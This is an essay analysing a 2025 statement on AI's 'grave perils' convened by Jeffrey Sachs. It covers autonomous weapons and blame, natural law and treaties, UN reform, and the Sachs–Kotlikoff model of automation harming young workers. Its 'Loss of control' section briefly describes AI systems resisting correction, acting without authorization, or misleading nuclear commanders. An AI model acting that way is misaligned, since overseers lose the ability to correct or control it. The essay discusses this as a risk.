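The list is brief, and the group does not explain how these harms arise, but it is useful because it covers harms with different causes. Wealth and power can concentrate even if every system works as intended and nobody breaks a law. Propaganda requires someone who wants to deceive, while addiction requires only a business that earns more when people cannot put their phones down. Addiction therefore fits awkwardly under "misuse", because the company may be using the technology as planned.

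The group names the state alongside the companies, which avoids the common mistake of assuming that moving power from one to the other solves the problem. Sachs went further at the Eastern Economic Forum in Russia in September 2026, where he described AI as turning into a kind of weapon and Silicon Valley as becoming an arms centre for the Pentagon, according to RT's *Джеффри Сакс* (2026), a Russian-language report from a state outlet. He also claimed that the fighting in Ukraine continues because the Pentagon wants to test its methods there. The report gives no evidence for this claim, which leaves out Russia's decision to invade and to keep fighting. His broader concern does not depend on it, because a government has less reason to limit what a technology company builds when its army is one of the company's important customers.

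### Who answers for a wrongful killing

The fourth peril is the most philosophical. For example, suppose an army releases a drone to search farmland for six hours and attack any rocket launcher it detects, with no further human decision. The software mistakes a truck carrying irrigation pipes for a launcher, and the drone kills the farmer and his daughter.

Punishing the drone would be pointless. The programmers never saw this truck, though they knew the software sometimes made mistakes. The officer who released the drone followed orders and had a test report that described the system as reliable. The minister who bought the system relied on the same report. Under the law of war, the state owes compensation for violations by its forces, but that payment does not identify anyone who made a wrong decision.

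The group does not discuss a case like this, but its premises suggest an answer. Practical wisdom is a virtue of persons, so responsibility has to be traced back to the last point at which a person could have exercised it, which was the release of the drone. By releasing it, the officer gave up her judgement for six hours over land where she knew there were farmers, and the people who approved the weapon made it normal for her to do so. Both she and they should answer for the deaths, in proportion to what they knew and could have refused.

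A critic could reply that this makes the officer a scapegoat, since she did what any competent officer would have done with the same information. That objection has some merit, but if nobody can fairly be blamed for what a weapon does, that is a reason not to use it at all. The case therefore supports a ban more than a better system for assigning blame.

Subsidiarity, which the group wants to apply to the UN as well as to nations, divides the work among several levels. The decision to attack a particular truck belongs to the officer on the spot, who can find out the most about it. Testing weapons, training officers and trying them for crimes belong to the national government, which has the courts and the money. A ban belongs above the national level, because a country that gives up autonomous weapons on its own may fear that its rivals will keep theirs. The Holy See Mission (2025) made the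 general point at the UN in October 2025, quoting the view that the common good is now "beyond the reach of individual States".

Subsidiarity also requires the higher level to be effective, and the group's own evidence on this is discouraging. The group notes that nearly 100 countries have signed the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but none of the nine that possess them has. A ban on autonomous weapons could likewise be signed only by countries that would never have built them.

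The group ended the statement by looking ahead to the fortieth anniversary, in 2026, of John Paul II's day of prayer for peace in Assisi. By then, the fourth peril had become a familiar subject there. Writing from Assisi after an international peace meeting that October, Asagiri (2026) asked in *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity’s Restraint* what happens when decisions about human life pass from people to machines.

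### From the Golden Rule to a rule about AI

People can agree on the Golden Rule and still disagree about almost any law on AI. For example, two officials could sincerely apply the rule to street cameras that recognise faces and reach opposite conclusions. One would gladly accept being watched in return for safer streets, and so is content to watch others, while the other would hate being watched and votes against the cameras.

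A treaty also needs details that moral principles do not provide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to stop companies and governments from building AI far more capable than people. It would limit the computation used in training, track AI chips, check how their owners use them and ban dangerous research by law. Someone has to set the computation limit and decide who may inspect a data centre. The proposal is detailed, but it acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

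Aquinas thought that everyone could know the most general principles of natural law, but that agreement becomes less certain as reasoning moves towards particular cases. People should return what they have borrowed, for example, but not to an owner who wants it back to attack their country. The Church, which hosted the meeting, bases its teaching against contraception on natural law, and Sachs, who convened the meeting, rejects that teaching. If they disagree about that case, natural law seems unlikely to settle what a government should do if it wants to inspect another country's chips.

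Recent diplomacy supports the objection too. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the organization is independent of the UN, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a UN forum that is advancing while China tries to build an alternative. The members of both could endorse the Golden Rule and still not settle which body should write the rules.

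The best reply is that the group never offered the Golden Rule as a complete code. It describes ethics as the "software" of cooperation, which needs institutions to run on, and it explicitly rejects a uniform set of values. Natural law theory also leaves some decisions to legislators. Aquinas held, for instance, that natural law requires wrongdoers to be punished but lets each community set the penalty. Similarly, a shared ethics could require a human to answer for every use of lethal force and leave the technical standards to a treaty.

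There is some evidence that religions can reach that first kind of agreement. Light of Truth reported that eleven world religions took part in the 2024 Hiroshima meeting, and Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís were among those who signed the Rome Call. In October 2025 Leo XIV asked the world's religious leaders to unite against unethical uses of AI, according to USCCB's *Pope calls for unity among world's religions to promote peace* (2025). These agreements cover principles and leave the harder work to governments.

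The group may not need natural law. Jacques Maritain, a French follower of Aquinas who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the 1940s, liked to tell of experts who agreed on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the group admires, dates from that period. If people can agree on what to forbid while disagreeing about why, the shared ethics that AI needs could contain much less than the one in the statement, and would probably be easier to agree on.

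### A reformed UN without a body for AI

The group is far more specific about the UN than about AI. It wants global taxes on the arms trade, shipping, aviation, international financial transactions, and carbon dioxide and methane emissions. It also wants to change the Security Council's rules so that a single country could no longer block the rest, and to add a world parliament alongside the General Assembly. It calls for a new financial system that spreads knowledge to all nations.

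None of these proposals creates an institution for AI, and the taxes do not fall on it directly. AI is also missing from the priorities the group sets for the UN, which include the climate, the oceans, biodiversity, nuclear disarmament and extreme poverty. The omission is strange because the statement attributes four "grave perils" to AI. The group mentions the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, where governments agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but does not take up either.

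Others have since been more definite. The dialogue first met in Geneva for two days in July 2026, with governments, companies, academics and civil society invited, according to the UN News report *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Chesterman and Hall (2026) used the occasion to call for an international AI agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. In November Guterres asked for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and a voice for the countries exposed to them, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*.

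In the group's defence, its subject was the whole system of international cooperation, on which an AI agency would depend. The agency would need money, which global taxes could provide. It may also need the Security Council to act against a country that breaks the rules, and today the United States, China or Russia could veto this. The call to spread knowledge to all nations could cover access to AI, though the group does not say so.

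This defence works only if the reforms can happen in time. Amending the UN Charter requires the approval of all five permanent members of the Security Council, so they would have to agree to limit their own veto. A government worried about AI would be unwise to wait for their agreement.

Sachs's later comments do not fill the gap. CGTN Europe credits China with a global vision for AI governance in the title of a short interview from July 2026, *Jeffrey Sachs* (2026). According to the caption, he calls AI the defining general-purpose technology of the age, with China and the United States in the lead. CGTN belongs to the Chinese state, and a title is weak evidence of what a guest thinks. It does not show that he wants the Shanghai organisation to do what the statement leaves undone.

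### Loss of control

The statement's most serious omission is the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI altogether. The fourth peril is related, but it concerns people who hand a decision to a machine and could take it back. It does not cover a system that resists correction or acts without authorization. Making an officer answerable for a drone gives her a reason to be careful, but it does not help if she cannot switch the drone off.

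AI companies now discuss the danger openly. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The fear was already well known in July 2025. *Antiqua et Nova*, which Vatican departments had issued six months earlier, mentioned researchers who saw an existential risk in autonomous weapons.

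The Nobel laureates' assembly of July 2026 gave the subject much more attention. Its members warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was eroding human control over decisions about survival (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, more than 200 people signed their declaration, which called for a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI.

Sachs expressed a similar fear in September 2026, when he told the Russian state broadcaster Vesti that societies must make sure AI does not get into critical systems and start acting on its own. Telyashev (2026), in *Профессор США выразил обеспокоенность технологиями искусственного интеллекта*, reports him as saying that armies, communications and nuclear weapons are all online, that AI could break into them, and that nobody has worked out how to keep nuclear weapons apart from a system that suddenly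 acts by itself. The worry is reasonable, because an AI system could mislead the people who give nuclear commands or enter the networks that supply them with warnings. But the claim that nuclear weapons are online is exaggerated if taken literally, since nuclear commands do not run over the public internet.

The interview is the best available defense of Sachs, and it shows that the omission in 2025 does not reflect a settled view that AI will stay under control. But the remark is Sachs's alone, was made fourteen months later, and is quoted in translation, and the group never adopted it. His warning is also narrower than Altman's. Sachs was worried about AI reaching weapons that people have already built. Disarmament, which the group made a priority for the UN, would reduce that danger, but it would do much less about an AI system that could cause a catastrophe by other means.

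## Wealth, work and who should share the gains from AI

The July 2025 statement lists the rapid concentration of wealth first among AI's perils but does not explain how AI would cause it. Sachs had already described one possible way with Laurence Kotlikoff, a Boston University economist who has long studied how one generation's finances affect the next. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) presents a small mathematical model in which better machines enrich people who are old when the machines arrive and leave every later generation worse off.

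### How better machines can hurt the young

People in the model live for two periods. When young, they have no skills and work for a wage. They spend part of it and save the rest to pay for machines and their own training. When old, they spend everything they earn from their skills and machines.

Machines can do the work of the young, but only skilled people can design and run them. If the machines suddenly improve, firms pay less for work that a machine does cheaply, so the young earn less. Skilled workers earn more because they have better equipment to direct. The old gain both from their skills and from owning the machines. The young save a fixed share of their wages, so they now save less. This leaves the economy with fewer machines and skills in the next period, and the next generation starts work on even lower pay. Wages eventually settle at a lower level.

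Whether better machines lower the unskilled wage depends partly on how easily firms can swap one input for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Let ε₁ be this elasticity between machines and unskilled workers, ε₂ the elasticity between skilled work and the routine output that machines and unskilled workers produce together, and θ the share of income that goes to skilled labour. The unskilled wage falls when ε₁ is greater than ε₂/θ. If skilled workers receive half of all income, ε₁ must be more than twice ε₂ for the wage to fall. In the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use because the algebra is easy, the two elasticities are equal, so better machines always raise the unskilled wage. Sachs and Kotlikoff think the frequent use of this function partly explains why economists dismiss the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines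 in the 1810s.

In their numerical example, machines and unskilled workers are perfect substitutes, and machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive.

| | Before | When the machines improve | Long run, no policy | Long run, with a levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Public payment to the young | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.15 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 2.15 |
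| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 | 1.75 |
| Lifetime wellbeing of those now young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 16.40 |

Without a policy, total output jumps from 18 to 52, then falls back to 23 as saving shrinks. The economy ends up a quarter larger than at the start, but young workers' wages are 60% lower.

"Misery" is a strong word for this result. The wellbeing score is the square root of consumption in youth multiplied by consumption in old age, so low consumption in youth reduces it sharply. The same figures imply that later generations consume about 1.0 when young and 20.6 when old, compared with 2.6 and 13.0 before. They are poor in the years when most people start families, but richer in old age than old people were before the machines improved.

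### A transfer that leaves both generations better off

Since the economy produces more, there is enough for everyone to gain. Sachs and Kotlikoff propose a one-off levy on the old when the machines improve. The government would take some of their machines, keep them, and pay most of the earnings to each new generation of young people. The levy is 18% of the machines according to the paper's text, but the figures in its table imply 22%. The old who pay it are still far better off than if the machines had never improved.

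A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why this can work. Suppose the young earn 100 and the old earn 200. Better machines change this to 80 and 240, so total income rises from 300 to 320, but the young lose 20. A transfer of 25 from old to young gives them 215 and 105 respectively, leaving both better off than before the change. Any transfer between 20 and 40 would do the same. If the young save a fifth of their income, their saving falls from 20 to 16 without the transfer but rises to 21 with it, which gives the next generation more machines and skills instead of fewer.

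The old may still refuse to pay, because they are better off with 240 than with 215. They may also have more influence over the tax law than people in their first jobs.

The levy also leaves wages unchanged. In the long run the young still earn 2.03 from work and receive 5.15 from the state, so about 70% of their income is a public dividend. This will satisfy an economist who looks only at consumption, but perhaps not a Church that cares about work for its own sake.

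Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies is the nearest current equivalent to Sachs and Kotlikoff's idea. According to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), 70% of Americans support making AI firms share stock with such a fund. The government Sachs and Kotlikoff describe owns machines directly, but the reasoning is similar: if income is moving from wages to ownership, the public should own some of the capital.

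Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda qualified Sachs's earlier findings in *Robots* (2015). They found that harm to the young is more likely when people save little. In some versions of their model, a small improvement in robots makes people poorer, while a large one eventually makes them richer. They again found that redistribution between generations could ensure that everyone gained.

### The model and the job market of 2026

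Several of the model's assumptions make its gloomy result more likely. The old save nothing, whereas real owners of technology companies reinvest much of what they earn. No capital arrives from abroad to replace the saving the young can no longer afford, and parents leave no inheritance. The young can do only the work that machines do, although new technology has often created jobs nobody had thought of.

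The historical evidence was mixed even in 2012. Sachs and Kotlikoff reported that the incomes of American men aged 45 to 54 were 4% above those of men aged 25 to 34 in 1950, and 41% above them in 2011. Among women, the gap narrowed slightly after 1970. They also accepted that competition from low-paid workers in China and India was partly responsible. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, a later paper in the same line of research, cites economists who argue that the timing of changes in American jobs since the 1970s does not fit an explanation based on robots.

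In a newer test, focused on generative AI, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. Their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The losses among the young were concentrated in work where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or growing where they mostly use it to assist workers.

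This is close to the age pattern that Sachs and Kotlikoff predicted. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest a similar reason, which is that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from years on the job, and a new accountant has mostly textbook knowledge.

The losses occur differently, however. Everyone in the model has a job, so the young lose through lower wages. In the payroll data, base pay has not adjusted, and the young lose because firms hire fewer of them. That may be worse for their prospects, because they miss the training that even a badly paid junior gets. The payroll records can't be used to test the model's prediction about later generations, because even the longest series begins only in January 2018.

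The cause is also uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. They report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) is more cautious, concluding that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs. It does see an apparent slowdown in the employment of young people, and adds that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway.

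Sachs has been less cautious. In December 2025 he argued that AI was already replacing human labour on a large scale and that the United States had no plan for it, according to the host's summary in Adam Taggart's financial newsletter, *Thoughtful Money*. The payroll data support this claim about replacement for new entrants to some occupations, but not for workers in general. Sachs's own January 2026 report, *Early U.S. Evidence Of AI Impacts On Jobs*, dealt with college-educated professionals. He now sees AI as a threat to this group, though in 2012 he had cited graduates' rising pay as evidence that smart machines helped skilled workers.

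### Sachs's programme for governments

Sachs described the policies he wants in a 2024 op-ed, *AI and the World Economy*, for the FII Institute, the foundation behind the annual investment conference in Riyadh. He expects millions of workers to lose their jobs and others to become more productive and better paid. For poor countries, he predicts great benefits in health care, education and administration, but also the serious loss of a way to grow rich. Countries such as South Korea did so by first exporting goods that took many workers to make, and he thinks robots have ended that option.

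He asks governments for four things:

- studies, in every country, of the changes ahead;
- new education and training for workers throughout the economy;
- public services that help the poor, and payments to people who lose jobs or earnings;
- new taxes on the digital economy to pay for all this.

Sachs gives no tax rates and does not say whether governments should tax profits, data, computing power or founders' fortunes. He calls the best form of taxation a key question for the future. The op-ed is therefore more a list of tasks than a plan, and the 2012 paper is more precise about who pays whom.

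In the op-ed, Sachs argues from economic history and the size of the fortunes in technology. He doesn't appeal to Church teaching, although he had belonged to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences for more than two years by then.

The universal destination of goods, the principle that the earth's goods exist for everyone, would still support much of the programme. Taxes on very large digital fortunes, public services and payments to displaced workers all spread the benefits of something that a few people own. The Church's teaching on work is a better basis for training, and the studies don't require a moral principle to justify them.

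The principle goes further than Sachs on ownership. Leo XIV wants algorithms and data to be shared more widely, while the op-ed would let companies keep everything they own but tax them. *Robots Are Us*, a paper Sachs wrote with Benzell, Kotlikoff and others, concluded that carefully designed redistribution can protect later generations but that making technology open-source by law can make matters worse, probably because firms will pay fewer people to write software if competitors can copy it for free. This shows that wider access and higher incomes are separate goals, but it does not refute the Pope, who did not propose such a law.

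### Work in the Pope's encyclical

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV treats work as more than a source of income. He takes from Leo XIII "the primacy of human labor over any mindset focused solely on finance or productivity". He also writes that AI, despite its promise to take over dull tasks, "frequently forces workers to adapt to the speed and demands of machines". Vatican departments had said almost the same in *Antiqua et Nova*. One example is a warehouse worker whose headset tells him where to walk and how fast.

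ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours innovation, argues that productivity and profits are not the problem. It says that everyone would be poor without productivity growth, and that without profits companies would not take the risks that eventually raise wages. Sachs and Kotlikoff acknowledge that average wages have long grown in line with average productivity, but their model concerns the people below the average. ITIF also overlooks the word "solely" in the Pope's sentence, which leaves room for profit as one aim among several.

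John Paul II wrote in 1981 that unemployment is always an evil. Francis wrote in *Laudato Si'* that financial help for the poor should be a provisional solution, and that the aim should be a dignified life through work. By that standard, the young people in the 2012 model who live mainly on a public dividend have enough money but are still owed the chance to support themselves through work.

### Which machines should companies build?

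Three days after the encyclical's release, Daron Acemoglu argued in a column that the Pope had not gone far enough on the most important question, which is what companies should design AI to do. In the column, which Social Europe republished in June 2026, he complained that the whole industry aims to imitate people and automate their tasks. He would rather have AI that lets people do more. An electrician could use it to diagnose a fault, a nurse to interpret symptoms, and a teacher to adapt lessons to each pupil.

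Acemoglu's criticism of the encyclical is fair but incomplete. Asking companies to design machines around workers is milder than asking them to give up the aim of replacing workers. But he overlooks a position close to his own in *Laudato Si'*, where Francis wrote eleven years earlier that technological progress should not aim to replace more and more human work.

Part of Acemoglu's argument has weakened. He wrote in the column that AI had not yet shown genuine creativity, and that people and machines should therefore do different things. By August he was telling Fortune (2026) that the models were making genuine advances in coding, science and mathematics, and he praised their work on proofs. The more such systems can do, the fewer tasks still require a human partner. His case now depends more on what happens to people when their work is no longer needed than on the limits of AI.

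Sachs proposes allowing labour-saving machines and sharing the income they generate. A country that refuses such a machine gives up the extra income that could have compensated the people who lose out. Officials are also poor judges of which inventions will replace workers, and often the same program can either replace workers or assist them. A hospital may use diagnostic software to help its nurses see more patients, or to employ fewer nurses. Taxes and transfers work in both cases, and governments already know how to run them.

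Acemoglu replies that governments have not done it. He writes that four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains at the top and eliminated many middle-skill jobs, and he sees little reason to expect better from a more powerful technology in fewer hands. This is his strongest point, because the transfer in the model requires the winners to give up income just as their wealth gives them more power to refuse, while good wages do not need a new vote every year. The payroll figures also give him some support, since employment held up where people used AI to assist workers. But that finding compares uses of AI in different occupations, and does not show that a government could move a whole industry from replacing workers to assisting them.

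Redirecting technology is also politically difficult, because a firm that automates may undercut one that keeps its staff, and a country that discourages automation may lose business to one that does not. Acemoglu wants public investment in AI that assists workers, and he wants people to have rights over the data that AI uses. These policies would change what companies find profitable, but they would have to outweigh the savings from a smaller payroll.

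Sachs and Acemoglu partly agree. Acemoglu told Fortune in February 2026 that wealth taxes may be necessary, and redistribution could pay for the tools he wants. But they would rely on different measures. In his models and his op-ed, Sachs takes the machines largely as given and considers how to divide the income, and he and Kotlikoff explicitly preferred transfers to preventing the use of machines. He says in *Smart machines and the future of jobs* that machines should work for people rather than for the few who control them, and he ends the op-ed by calling on readers to shape the changes ahead. Neither text proposes a way to influence what engineers build, though.

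Poor countries are the hardest case for his approach. If a robot in Ohio replaces a seamstress in Dhaka, the United States can tax the gain, while Bangladesh bears the loss and cannot tax the robot's owner. Acemoglu warned that automation would be a disaster for places where a decent job is the only reliable way out of poverty, and his warning applies most strongly to these countries. The global taxes in the July 2025 statement could move money to them, but the group did not propose a tax on AI.
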